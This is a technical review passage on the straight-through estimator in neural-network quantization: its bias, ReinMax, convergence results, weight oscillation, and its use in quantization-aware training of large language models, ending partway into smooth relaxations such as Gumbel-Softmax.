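There is a reason why a slope can stand in for a difference. Shekhovtsov and Yanush start from an exact formula for the gradient of a layer of random units, in which each unit contributes the change in loss from flipping that unit alone. Computing these changes exactly would mean running the rest of the network again for every unit. Instead, one can take the slope at the sampled output and extend it in a straight line to the opposite value. With outputs $x_i = \pm 1$,

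$$L(x) - L(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ flipped}) \approx 2x_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}.$$

A single backward pass computes all the slopes, which gives Hinton's version of the STE. With one random layer, this straight-line step is the only approximation, so the estimator is unbiased whenever the loss is linear in each output with the others held fixed. This condition holds for a product such as $x_1 x_2 x_3$ but not for a square such as $x_1^2$. For networks with several random layers, *Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks* (2020) obtains the STE by also linearizing the probabilities of the units, which adds another source of error.

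Shekhovtsov and Yanush's derivation describes a random unit as a sign function whose input contains noise. The correct substitute slope for the backward pass is then proportional to the probability density of that noise. Logistic noise gives the sigmoid's derivative, and uniform noise between −1 and 1 gives the clipped rule that Courbariaux and colleagues used. On this account, a substitute slope that doesn't match the noise introduces further bias.

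Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation*, extended the result to units that choose among any number of categories, with the softmax replacing the sigmoid. They proved that the expected STE gradient equals a first-order approximation of the true gradient, corresponding to the forward Euler method in numerical analysis. Their proof covers only the form of the STE that keeps the softmax derivative. *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020) had described straight-through estimators as not known to be unbiased for any gradient, while *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) calls the STE an unbiased estimator of a first-order approximation. The two descriptions are compatible because, with several units, that approximation need not be the gradient of any function.

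The error of this first-order approximation can be large, because such approximations are good over short distances and this one has to cover the whole distance from one output to the other. In the example, using the slope at 0 to estimate the change in loss from 0 to 1 gives −0.9, and using the slope at 1 gives +1.1. The actual change is +0.1.

The average of those two predictions is exactly 0.1. Liu and colleagues based the ReinMax estimator on this idea, using a second-order rule, Heun's method. Wang and Bui (2026) explain it more simply in *Beyond ReinMax*. The change in loss between two outputs is the area under the curve of the loss's slope. The STE approximates that area with a rectangle whose height is the slope at one end, and ReinMax uses a trapezoid based on the slopes at both ends. The trapezoid is exact if the slope changes at a constant rate, so ReinMax has no bias when the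 loss is quadratic.

A single sample gives the slope at only one end, so ReinMax weights each sample's slope differently from the STE to get the average right. For a binary unit, it multiplies $f'(b)$ by half the probability of the opposite output, whereas the STE always multiplies by $p(1-p)$. The table compares the estimators on the example with $p = 0.3$.

| Estimator | Value if $b = 0$ | Value if $b = 1$ | Average | Standard deviation |
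|---|---|---|---|---|
| STE | −0.189 | 0.231 | −0.063 | 0.19 |
| REINFORCE | −0.061 | 0.212 | 0.021 | 0.12 |
| REINFORCE, best constant | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0 |
| ReinMax | −0.135 | 0.385 | 0.021 | 0.24 |

ReinMax is somewhat noisier than the STE here and much noisier when one output is rare. For a unit with $p = 0.01$, it gives the rare output 50 times the weight that the STE does.

Wang and Bui measured this on a small variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a random code and reconstructs the image from it. The standard deviation was 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for the STE. They then designed two variants of ReinMax with slightly more bias but less variance. After training on MNIST with the smallest code, the loss was 136.4 for the STE, 125.1 for ReinMax and 124.9 for the better variant. With the code that had the most categories per unit, the losses were 114.0,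 101.1 and 100.2. Most of the gain therefore comes from removing the first-order error, and a small part comes from then reducing the variance at the expense of some added bias. Improving on the trapezoid rule is difficult because Simpson's rule, the next step up, needs the slope halfway between two outputs, where the network never operates.

Hooper and Shekhovtsov (2026), in *Generalized and Optimal Straight-Through Estimators*, treat the trade-off between bias and variance as an optimization problem. They define a family of estimators that includes many existing ones and look for the member with the least variance under constraints that limit the bias. Their results cover units that output integers and units that choose a category, and they report a better trade-off than earlier estimators on synthetic problems.

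The effect of the bias depends on the size of the network. Shekhovtsov and Yanush trained an autoencoder that encoded documents as 8, 64 or 256 random bits, and compared several estimators with a nearly exact gradient, computed by averaging 1,000 samples from an unbiased method. With few bits, the biased estimators consistently gave gradients in wrong directions. They became more accurate with more bits, as the theory predicts, because flipping one of many units changes the loss less, and a straight line fits the loss better over a shorter distance. With 8 and 64 bits, training with the STE appeared to stall or even raise the loss. Switching to the unbiased method then reduced the loss rapidly, which they attribute to correcting a systematic error that had built up. They still concluded that biased estimators can perform significantly better than unbiased ones if something corrects that error.

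### Rounding without randomness

Most quantized networks round deterministically, so the exact gradient is zero. The literal definition of bias still applies, but it is a useless standard because an unbiased estimator would also have to average zero. The bias of the STE is then the entire STE gradient.

In *Overcoming Oscillations in Quantization-Aware Training*, Nagel, Fournarakis and colleagues (2022) object to how the word "biased" has spread. Several papers have repeated Bengio and colleagues' remark about random units as a fundamental drawback of the STE for quantization, without defining what bias means there. Nagel and colleagues accept that the gradients for the latent weights are in some sense wrong. But like Helwegen and colleagues, they regard latent weights as only stores of past updates, so they think a comparison with the floating-point gradient "can be misleading and nonconstructive".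 They also criticize papers that promise to reduce the STE's "gradient error" without showing where the error comes from or how large it is.

The objection is fair about the definition, but the STE may still have a systematic error under deterministic rounding. A critic who claims it does has to specify the standard of comparison. Several standards are possible, and they lead to different answers.

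One benchmark for the STE gradient is the finite difference, which is the change in loss when the rounded weight moves to the next level, divided by the distance. For the earlier weight of 0.234, with an input of 3 and a target of 1, the STE gradient is −2.4. Moving the rounded weight up from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the loss from 0.16 to 0.01, a rate of −1.5. Moving it down to 0.1 raises the loss to 0.49, a rate of −3.3. The STE gradient is halfway between the two rates, and for a squared error its difference from each is proportional to the step size. By this measure, each extra bit over the same range roughly halves the error, and binary weights have the largest error.

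The STE gradient can have the wrong sign here too. The best unrounded weight is 1/3. When the weight rounds to 0.3, the STE gradient is −0.6, which pushes the latent weight up towards the next level, 0.4, even though the loss there is 0.04, four times the loss at 0.3. Once the latent weight passes the threshold at 0.35, the gradient becomes +1.2 and pushes it back down twice as hard. The latent weight therefore oscillates around the threshold, and the rounded weight spends about two thirds of its time at 0.3 and one third at 0.4. Its average is 1/3, a value the quantizer cannot produce. This is the deterministic counterpart of the random unit that settled at $p = 0.45$. Nagel and colleagues analysed this kind of oscillation in a regression with one weight and found that it happens at any learning rate. They also compare it to random rounding, in which the probability of each level depends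 on how close it is to the unrounded value.

Another standard is the gradient of a smoothed loss. Adding random noise to the latent weight before rounding, then averaging the loss over the noise, replaces the flat steps with slopes. With uniform noise one step wide, the weight of 0.234 rounds to 0.3 with probability 0.34 and to 0.2 otherwise, and the gradient of the expected loss is −1.5. Bias again has its ordinary meaning, but its size depends on the choice of noise, and the finished network will run without noise. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) interprets surrogate gradients in general as approximations to the true gradient of a noisy network. It also warns that "straight-through" can mean either the crude replacement of a derivative by 1 or the estimator derived for random units, which adds to the confusion about bias.

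*Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that choosing a smoother surrogate to reduce this mismatch would help. It proves that, at a small enough learning rate, a large class of substitute gradients for weights is equivalent to the plain STE, once one adjusts the initial weights and the learning rate. Two surrogates can thus differ in how close they are to a smoothed gradient and still train much the same network. *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* (Yang and Aamodt, 2025) treats the STE's gradients for quantized weights as high-quality but biased, and combines them with zeroth-order estimates, which are computed from changes in the loss rather than by backpropagation. These estimates are unbiased but can take a lot of computation, so the method uses the STE to guide them. With perturbations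 of a fixed size, though, they are unbiased estimates of the gradient of a smoothed loss, not of the staircase's gradient.

The distribution of the training data can also smooth the loss. If a network has one hidden layer of binary activations and the inputs vary continuously, the loss averaged over all inputs changes smoothly with the weights, and its gradient is generally not zero. The STE can be compared with this gradient, and some of the convergence proofs rely on it. But Shekhovtsov and Yanush point out that with two hidden binary layers, the average loss is still not smooth in the weights of the second.

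One can also compare where training ends instead of comparing gradients. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator* (Ichikawa, Kashiwamura and Sakata, 2025) does this for linear regression with rounded weights and inputs. It calculates how much worse the model that STE training converges to is than the unquantized one, as a function of the quantizer's bit width and range. This gap includes the unavoidable error from having few levels as well as any error due to the STE.

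For training, the most relevant standard may be the weakest, which is whether a step against the STE gradient leads toward a lower quantized loss. An estimate can be far too large or too small and still pass. The weight at 0.234 passes, since its next level up is better, and the weight at 0.3 fails. Shekhovtsov and Yanush give a sufficient condition for a layer of binary units, with the gradient of the corresponding random network as the reference. If the slope of the loss with respect to each output changes by at most $\Lambda$ per unit of that output, the deterministic STE points in a broadly correct direction whenever every slope is at least

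$$\Lambda + 2\Lambda(1 - p^*)$$

in size, where $p^*$ is the probability that the random network would produce the same outputs as the deterministic one. The condition is easiest to meet when the loss is nearly straight and the units are nearly certain of their outputs. It becomes harder to meet near a minimum, where the slopes shrink but the curvature remains.

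## When does training with it succeed, and when does it fail?

Theorists have proved that training with the STE succeeds in several models much simpler than a deep network. Deep networks usually train well with it too, and researchers have traced many of the failures to two causes. An unsuitable surrogate slope can push the weights away from a good solution, and a rounded weight can keep jumping between two levels instead of settling.

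### A model in which the estimator provably works

Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*, asked why stepping against something that is not the gradient of the loss should reduce the loss. They call the STE's output the coarse gradient and point out that it is generally not the gradient of any function. Their model is a network with two layers:

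$$y(Z, v, w) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i\, \sigma(Z_i \cdot w), \qquad \sigma(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & x > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The input $Z$ consists of $m$ patches. The first layer multiplies each patch $Z_i$ by the same weights $w$ and outputs 1 if the result is positive. The second layer computes a weighted sum of these outputs, with weights $v$. Only the activations are quantized. The labels come from a network of the same form with hidden weights $v^*$ and $w^*$, so a perfect solution exists. The entries of $Z$ are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution, and training data is unlimited.

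With unlimited data, the average loss has a true gradient that the STE's gradient can be compared with. For a single patch with $v = v^* = 1$, the two networks disagree on a fraction $\theta/\pi$ of inputs, where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $w^*$. Half the squared error therefore averages $\theta/2\pi$, which falls smoothly as $w$ turns towards $w^*$. Yin and colleagues call this average the population loss. Backpropagation cannot compute its gradient, because it differentiates one example at a time and gets zero each time.

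Yin and colleagues compared the slopes of three functions as substitutes for the derivative of $\sigma$: the identity, the ReLU and the clipped ReLU. The ReLU, $\max(x, 0)$, is a standard activation function with slope 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. The clipped ReLU stops rising at 1, so its slope is 1 only between 0 and 1. For the ReLU, the inner product of the expected coarse gradient and the population gradient with respect to $w$ is

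$$\frac{\sin\theta}{2\,(2\pi)^{3/2}\,\|w\|}\,(v \cdot v^*)^2 \;\geq\; 0.$$

When it is positive, the two gradients point less than 90 degrees apart, so a small enough step against the coarse gradient lowers the population loss. The clipped ReLU has the same property. Yin and colleagues prove that with either surrogate and a small enough learning rate, the loss falls steadily from any starting point, as long as $w$ doesn't shrink towards zero. The weights converge to a minimum or a saddle point. The minimum may not be the best one, because this model can have a spurious local minimum where $w$ points exactly opposite to $w^*$.

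The identity passes the same test of direction, since its inner product with the population gradient is twice that of the ReLU. The problem is the length of its coarse gradient. A step of size $\eta$ lowers the loss in proportion to $\eta$ times the inner product, but it can also raise the loss in proportion to $\eta^2$ times the squared length of the coarse gradient. With the ReLU, this length shrinks as the weights approach any minimum, so one small learning rate works throughout. With the identity, the length generally stays above zero at the spurious minimum while the inner product vanishes, so the loss starts to rise. For two patches with $v^* = (1, 0)$, the spurious minimum has $v = (-1/3,\, 2/3)$. The expected ReLU gradient for $w$ is zero there, whereas the identity's has length 0.089.

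At the global minimum of this model, however, the identity's expected gradient does vanish, so the theorem predicts instability only near a poor solution. The evidence that the identity is unstable near good solutions is experimental.

### The same three surrogates in deeper networks

Yin and colleagues trained three image classifiers with 2-bit or 4-bit activations and full-precision weights, starting from pretrained full-precision versions. They trained LeNet-5, a small network, on MNIST digits, and the deeper VGG-11 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. The table gives validation accuracy in per cent.

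| Network | Activation bits | Identity | ReLU | Clipped ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 2 | 98.49 | 99.24 | 99.23 |
| LeNet-5 | 4 | 98.98 | 99.32 | 99.24 |
| VGG-11 | 2 | 86.58 | 88.69 | 90.92 |
| VGG-11 | 4 | 90.19 | 92.01 | 92.08 |
| ResNet-20 | 2 | 46.52 | 48.05 | 88.39 |
| ResNet-20 | 4 | 54.16 | 86.59 | 91.24 |

The choice of surrogate hardly matters on the small network, but on ResNet-20 it determines whether training works. To check that the identity was unstable at good solutions and had not just got stuck before reaching them, Yin and colleagues started training with it from good 4-bit ResNet-20 solutions found with the other two surrogates. Even at a learning rate of 0.00001, the training loss and validation error rose significantly within 20 epochs (passes through the training data). After another 200 epochs at normal learning rates, the network ended at a much worse solution.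 Training with the ReLU also drifted away from good 2-bit solutions, but more slowly.

The theory gives ReLU and clipped ReLU the same guarantee, so it does not predict the 40-point gap between them on the 2-bit ResNet-20, the largest in the table. Yin and colleagues explain the gap by noting that a quantized activation levels off at its top level, as the clipped ReLU does, while the plain ReLU keeps passing gradients to inputs that can no longer change the output. Courbariaux and colleagues had already limited gradients to inputs within a set range for sign functions. According to Nagel and colleagues, this limit is now part of the most widely used form of the STE in QAT.

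### Limited data, binary weights and generalization

Jeong, Xin and Yin (2025), in *Beyond Discreteness*, dropped the assumption of unlimited data and rounded the weights as well. They keep the two-layer network and Gaussian inputs, but each of the $n$ first-layer weights is now $+1/\sqrt{n}$ or $-1/\sqrt{n}$, and the second layer is fixed and known. Training has $N$ examples, whose labels may contain noise. The backward pass uses the ReLU's slope for the activations and the identity for the weights. They prove that, for every possible setting $w$ of the binary weights,

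$$\text{coarse gradient} \approx \frac{\|v\|^2}{2\sqrt{2\pi}}\,(w - w^*),$$

with an error in each coordinate of order $\sqrt{n/N}$. A latent weight with the wrong sign thus gets a steady push towards the right one, and a latent weight with the right sign gets almost none.

The push outweighs the error once $N$ exceeds a constant times $n^2$. Each latent weight then crosses to the wrong side of zero only briefly. Averaging the binary weights over a long enough run and rounding the average gives exactly $w^*$. For all the weights to be right at the same moment, the proof needs on the order of $n^4$ examples. With 100 weights, ignoring constants, that means 10,000 examples for the average and 100 million for the weights themselves. Even then, the weights may not stay at the solution if the labels are noisy. Jeong and colleagues prove that they return to it infinitely often and, with probability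 of roughly at least one half over the draw of the data, also leave it infinitely often.

The experiments support the $n^2$ requirement for the average, but also show that the guarantee fails for some non-Gaussian inputs. Normalizing the data improved the results, which is encouraging for deep networks because most of them have normalization layers. However, the proof still assumes that the labels were generated by hidden binary weights, which is not the case when a deep network is trained on photographs.

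Ichikawa and colleagues also studied how training unfolds in their linear regression with rounded weights and inputs, which has no hidden layer. The data are Gaussian, and every step uses a fresh example. As the number of weights grows, the error on new data follows a deterministic curve, which closely matched simulations with 900 weights. The error stays on a plateau, drops sharply and then levels off, at a lower value if the weights have more bits. The timing depends on the quantizer's range. With 3-bit weights, a range of ±0.25 slowed training and raised the final error, while wider ranges made the drop come earlier. A long plateau therefore doesn't prove that training has failed. With 3-bit inputs, the error sometimes rose again before settling. For some ranges, though, training with coarse inputs stayed stable at a higher learning rate than unquantized regression does.

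Unlike these results, *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (Ying, 2026) bounds the error of an STE-trained network on unseen data without assuming how the data were generated. The network has binary activations and separates two classes, labelled $y = \pm 1$. Training starts with all first-layer weights at zero, keeps the second layer fixed, and uses the identity STE with the hinge loss, which is zero once an example is classified correctly by a set margin.

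Every hidden unit then receives the same update up to its sign, so each first-layer weight vector stays equal to either a shared vector $u$ or its negative. The network predicts class +1 when $u \cdot x$ is positive and −1 when it is negative. If the network is wide enough, training adds $\eta y x$ to $u$ after each mistake and leaves $u$ unchanged otherwise. This is the perceptron, a 1950s learning rule for linear classifiers, so standard tools apply.

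Ying uses algorithmic stability, a measure of how much the trained weights change when someone replaces one training example. With $n$ examples and $n^2$ steps, the expected loss on new data exceeds that of any fixed competing vector by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. This holds for a related smooth-sided loss on $u$, which charges for the size of each mistake, and not for the network's own loss. There is a stronger result for data that a linear classifier can separate with margin $\gamma$. If no input is longer than $R$, the perceptron makes at most $R^2/\gamma^2$ mistakes, and a version of the network picked at random from one pass through the data has an expected error rate of at most

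$$\frac{R^2}{\gamma^2 n}.$$

With $R = 1$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and 10,000 examples, that is 1%. The result needs no Gaussian inputs and no hidden network behind the labels. But the trained network behaves exactly like a linear classifier, so it gains nothing from its hidden layer. The identity, which was unstable in Yin and colleagues' analysis, is safe here because the second layer never moves and the first starts at zero.

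### Gradients that register the cost of rounding

Li, Ma and Cui (2026), in *Understanding Quantization-Aware Training*, use the shape of the loss around a pretrained network to explain what QAT offers beyond extra training. In their picture, full-precision training follows a river of low loss along a valley floor. The floor is nearly flat on either side of the river, in a region they call the basin, and the walls beyond it are steep. Rounding can move a network from the basin onto a wall.

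In an example with one weight, the loss is zero between −0.6 and 0.6 and $5(|w| - 0.6)^2$ outside that interval, and the quantizer rounds to the nearest whole number. A pretrained weight of 0.55 has zero loss, but it rounds to 1, where the loss is 0.8. Further full-precision training doesn't change the weight, because the gradient at 0.55 is zero. QAT evaluates the gradient at the rounded weight, where it is 4. With a learning rate of 0.01, two updates take the latent weight from 0.55 to 0.51 and then to 0.47, which rounds to 0. The loss and gradient there are both zero, so the weight stops moving. QAT recovers because it uses the slope at 1 to update a weight at 0.55, an error that a critic would call bias.

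Li and colleagues prove a general version for networks with rounded weights. If the pretrained weights lie in the basin but their rounded values do not, STE training brings the rounded weights into the basin within a bounded number of steps. The learning rate must be small, the walls steep, and the basin wide compared with the combined rounding error of all the weights. This last condition is demanding because that error grows with the size of the network. It is also stricter than necessary, since the single weight above recovers without meeting it. Using fewer bits increases the rounding error and the bound on the number of steps, until the theorem no longer applies. Even when it applies, it does not guarantee that the rounded weights stay in the basin after they first enter it.

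In their experiments, both approaches had the same amount of training. Starting from a partly trained ResNet-20, one copy had 20 epochs of QAT, and another had 20 more epochs at full precision followed by AdaRound, a PTQ method that chooses which way to round each weight. At 2 bits, QAT reached 87.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the alternative reached 84.5%. For the deeper ResNet-56, the figures were 90.5% and 89.1%. At 3 and 4 bits, the two approaches were within about a quarter of a point of each other. The gap was larger for DeiT-Tiny, a small image transformer, on ImageNet. With 3-bit weights, QAT reached 66.6%, while extra full-precision training followed by GPTQ, another PTQ method, reached 56.7%. More training alone therefore does not explain QAT's advantage at low precision.

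The evidence for the basin itself is less direct. Li and colleagues plotted the loss along lines and planes through weight space and found the expected flat floor and steep walls, but a few slices can't establish the basin's shape across millions of dimensions. In a language model with 213 million parameters and 4-bit weights, QAT and GPTQ moved the weights in almost perpendicular directions, 92 degrees apart, and QAT moved them a much shorter distance. That experiment was run only once. The theory also leaves out rounded activations and learned step sizes.

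### Weights that never settle

In the example of the basin, the gradient reaches zero at one of the levels, so the weight can stop. Usually the best value lies between two levels, and the latent weight then oscillates around a threshold, like the earlier weight whose best value was 1/3. To see what this costs, take the levels 0.5 and 1.0, a target of 0.8, an input of 1 and half the squared error as the loss. The gradient is −0.3 when the weight rounds to 0.5 and +0.2 when it rounds to 1.0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the latent weight can repeat this cycle around the threshold at 0.75 forever:

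| Latent weight | Rounded weight | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.735 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| 0.765 | 1.0 | +0.2 |
| 0.745 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| 0.775 | 1.0 | +0.2 |
| 0.755 | 1.0 | +0.2 |

The next update returns the latent weight to 0.735. The rounded weight is 1.0 in 60% of the steps and averages 0.8, the target. But the network never uses the average, so its loss averages 0.03, whereas a weight that stayed at 1.0 would have a loss of 0.02. If training stops on the first or third row, the finished model has the worse level and a loss of 0.045.

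A smaller learning rate narrows the band in which the latent weight moves but, as Nagel and colleagues found, doesn't change how often it oscillates. The frequency is the distance from the target to the nearest level, divided by the spacing between levels. Here it is $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$, or two round trips every five training steps, as in the table. Surrogates that multiply the gradient by a positive factor don't stop the oscillation either, because the gradients on the two sides of the rounding threshold still have opposite signs.

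The same error appears in Ichikawa and colleagues' regression. For small learning rates, rounding the weights adds an error proportional to $\Delta^2 p(1-p)$, where $\Delta$ is the step size and $p$ is the position of the ideal weight between its two neighbouring levels. With $\Delta = 0.5$ and $p = 0.6$ this is 0.06, the average squared error in the example. Adding a bit over the same range cuts $\Delta^2$ to about a quarter of its value.

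### Oscillation in real networks

Nagel and colleagues count an oscillation each time a rounded weight changes level in the opposite direction to its previous change. They use a running average to track how often this happens to each weight, and call a weight oscillating if that frequency exceeds 0.005. In MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier for phones and their main test case, 4.93% of the weights were still oscillating after training on ImageNet with 3-bit weights. In some layers, a large share of the latent weights lay right at the thresholds.

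Much of the damage came through batch normalization, which rescales a layer's inputs using their mean and variance and keeps running averages of these statistics for use after training. The averages are accurate if the weights change slowly near the end of training. But an oscillating weight changes by a full quantization step at a time, so the averages can mix statistics from different versions of the network and match none of them. The effect is worst in layers where each output depends on only a few weights, because the jumps have little chance to cancel out. In one such layer of MobileNetV2, which has many of them, the KL divergence between the recorded and actual statistics reached 55.4. ResNet-18 has many more weights per output, and the divergence never exceeded 0.013 in the layers examined.

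This fault is easy to repair. Recomputing the statistics on a small amount of data after training raised the accuracy of the 3-bit MobileNetV2 from 64.97% to 69.50% and reduced the standard deviation between runs from 1.23 points to 0.04. The accuracy gain was 2 points at 4 bits and 0.1 at 8 bits. For ResNet-18, it was less than 0.1 at every precision tested.

A smaller loss of accuracy remains after the repair, because some weights end training at the wrong level. Nagel and colleagues took the trained 3-bit network and randomly set each oscillating weight to one of the two levels it had moved between, with probability proportional to the time it had spent at each. On average these networks were as good as the original, so the levels where training ended were no better than a random draw. The best one outperformed the original. Choosing between the two levels by optimization instead raised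 accuracy from 69.50% to 70.12%.

They then proposed two ways to prevent oscillation during training. Dampening adds a penalty to the loss,

$$\lambda\, \|\hat{w} - w\|^2,$$

which pulls each latent weight towards its current level and away from the threshold. Freezing fixes a weight for the rest of training once its oscillation frequency passes a limit. It rounds a running average of the weight's past levels to decide where to fix it, much as Jeong and colleagues' theorem recovers the right binary weights by rounding an average. In the example above, the average of 0.8 would round to 1.0, the better level.

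Dampening and freezing both work best if they start gently and become stricter, because weights must be free to change level early in training. A strong constant penalty cut the share of oscillating weights to 0.01%, but accuracy was 68.57%, almost a point lower than training without either method. With a gradual schedule, dampening reached 70.37% and freezing 70.33%, both after recomputing the statistics. Dampening lengthens training by about a third, while freezing adds almost no time.

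With 3-bit weights and activations, dampening reached 67.8% accuracy on MobileNetV2, compared with 65.3% for standard QAT with learned step sizes. On the smaller MobileNetV3, the figures were 59.0% and 52.0%. Freezing was within 0.2 points of dampening on both networks. The standard QAT results for these two networks come from another group's paper, so other training details may explain some of the difference. On EfficientNet-lite, where Nagel and colleagues ran the baseline themselves, the gain was 1.4 points.

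### Later findings, and a case for oscillation

Other groups have since found oscillation in many kinds of network. *Reducing the Side-Effects of Oscillations in Training of Quantized YOLO Networks* (2023) reports it in a 4-bit object detector, whose learned step sizes also failed to settle by the end of training. In a 2-bit image transformer, *Oscillation-free Quantization for Low-bit Vision Transformers* (2023) tracked the weights closest to a threshold. These weights gradually moved away, but others took their place, so the number near a threshold did not fall. Training for longer is therefore unlikely to stop the oscillation. *Quantization-Aware Pre-Training with Constrained Empirical Weight Distribution* (2026) finds that some substitute gradients are less prone to oscillation than others, but none is immune. It suppresses the oscillation by constraining the distribution of the weights.

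Other remedies act on the quantizer or the optimizer. The survey *Low-bit Model Quantization for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes hysteresis quantization, in which a weight's level changes only after the weight moves well past a threshold. *Oscillation-Reduced MXFP4 Training for Vision Transformers* (2025) updates oscillating weights less often but in larger steps, which can move them well away from the threshold.

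Wenshøj, Pepin and Selvan (2025), in *Oscillations Make Neural Networks Robust to Quantization*, argue that oscillation is what makes QAT work. For a linear model with one weight, they split the STE gradient into two parts:

$$\underbrace{x\,(wx - y)}_{\text{full-precision gradient}} + \underbrace{x^2\,(\hat{w} - w)}_{\text{effect of rounding}}$$

The second part pushes the latent weight away from its level and towards the nearest threshold. Wenshøj and colleagues added a similar push to ordinary full-precision training, with no quantizer in the main loss. This made the weights oscillate, and after rounding to 3 or 4 bits the networks were about as accurate as networks trained with QAT. They also performed better than QAT networks at precisions other than the one used in training. This may be because a weight near a threshold can round either way, so the network has to learn to tolerate both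 values.

This push is the opposite of dampening, which pulls weights back to their levels. But the two sets of results conflict less than this suggests, because Nagel and colleagues also found that suppressing oscillation too early or too strongly lowers accuracy, and their gains came from stopping it near the end of training. The tests also differed. Wenshøj and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and a small transformer on CIFAR-10, and did not test the compact ImageNet classifiers in which oscillation did the most harm. Their method matched QAT only at 3 bits and above, so it is unclear whether oscillation is enough to explain QAT's success with the coarsest quantizers.

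## Why is it still used when there are alternatives?

Researchers have proposed many replacements for the STE since 2013, but Song and colleagues still describe it as the most widely used surrogate gradient in QAT. Meanwhile, QAT has spread from small image classifiers to some of the largest language models.

### Who trains with it

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two mixture-of-experts language models, with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. Each layer contains many subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The experts take up much of the memory, so after pretraining, DeepSeek trained the models to work with expert weights in MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format in which blocks of 32 numbers share a scale. The optimizer keeps 32-bit latent weights, and the backward pass is equivalent to the STE, according to the report. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) extends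 QAT to the main key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. Going from 8 to 4 bits nearly halves the cache's size.

*InfiX-V1* (2026) uses the same format and also names the STE. It rounds only the experts' weights and leaves all activations at 16 bits. One motive is reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from their scores. Generating the answers takes most of the time, and 4-bit weights make it faster. Running the quantizer in the training copy as well keeps that copy's token probabilities close to those of the copy that generates the answers.

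Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking uses 4-bit integer weights in its experts, which roughly doubled its generation speed, according to DeepInfra's *Kimi K2 Thinking*. LMSYS (2026) has reproduced the approach in open-source software. Google released QAT versions of Gemma 4 in five sizes in June 2026, as Android Authority (2026) reported. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes 2-bit QAT for a phone model with about 3 billion parameters, and Apple also used QAT to compress its third generation of models, one of which generates images. QAT does not require the STE, since any surrogate gradient would work, but DeepSeek and InfiX explicitly state that they use the STE.

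### What QAT gains over rounding a finished model

QAT takes more compute than PTQ, so it is worth using only if it gives better results. *QUASAR* (2026) argues that PTQ is becoming brittle on newer models because they reason over long contexts, where rounding errors can accumulate. *TRACE* (2026) measured the difference on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. When three PTQ methods were applied after reinforcement learning at 16 bits, the resulting models averaged 70.4, 71.0 and 71.4 on four coding and mathematics benchmarks. When the model instead generated its answers at 4 bits throughout reinforcement learning, so that it could adapt, it averaged 75.3, compared with 74.9 for the 16-bit model.

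QAT can also do worse than PTQ. Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*, compared the two on NVIDIA models in NVFP4, a 4-bit format that groups numbers into blocks of 16. They also tried distillation, which trains the quantized model to match the output probabilities of the 16-bit original instead of the text in the training data. The table gives scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

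| Model | 16-bit | PTQ | QAT | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Nemotron Super V1 | 46.0 | 32.3 | 41.5 | 45.6 |
| Nemotron Nano V2 | 71.1 | 69.8 | 67.1 | 71.5 |
| AceReason Nemotron 1.1 | 63.5 | 58.7 | 46.1 | 62.0 |

QAT recovered two thirds of what the first model had lost, but lowered AceReason's score by another 12.6 points. AceReason had learned much of its skill through reinforcement learning, and QAT then trained it on example answers from an earlier stage, which overwrote some of that skill. Distillation used the same examples and the same 4-bit format, and also needs a surrogate gradient, so the damage came from the training objective, not the estimator. On Llama Nemotron, the QAT model almost exactly matched the original's loss on held-out text, but its output probabilities had moved far from the original's, with a KL divergence of 0.311 compared with 0.004 for distillation.

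The number of bits matters more than any of this. In the results Song and colleagues collected, 8-bit training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only 0.26 points, and some image classifiers with 4-bit weights and activations matched full precision. At 2 bits, a small image transformer lost 7.8 points, and a 7-billion-parameter language model with 2-bit weights lost 4.7 points on zero-shot tasks. They also warn that 4-bit models whose perplexity has barely changed may do much worse at multi-step arithmetic.

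### Smoothing the staircase

REINFORCE and ReinMax reduce or remove the bias for random units, but they don't apply to ordinary rounding, which is deterministic. The main alternatives for QAT change the quantizer, its slope or the training objective.

A smooth relaxation replaces the quantizer's staircase with a smooth curve in the forward pass and sharpens the curve during training. Differentiable Soft Quantization (DSQ) builds this curve from pieces of the tanh function. The gradient is exact for the network being trained, but that network differs from the deployed one until the curve becomes a staircase.

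Sharpening the curve also makes the gradient erratic. The curve must rise by one level over each step of the staircase, so its slope averages 1 however sharp it is. If the whole rise happens within 1% of the step, the slope averages 100 there and is zero elsewhere, so its variance over the step is at least 99. Chen and colleagues prove that the variance of DSQ's slope grows without limit as the curve approaches true rounding. DSQ is also slow because it evaluates an exponential for every rounded number. Training a 1-billion-parameter model took 0.64 GPU-days with DSQ and 0.45 with the STE.

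The Gumbel-Softmax, which two groups introduced independently in 2016, relaxes a random choice among categories, and the categories can be quantization levels. If level $i$ has probability $\pi_i$, the method adds a random number $g_i$ from the Gumbel distribution to $\log \pi_i$ and computes

$$y_i = \frac{e^{(\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau}}.$$

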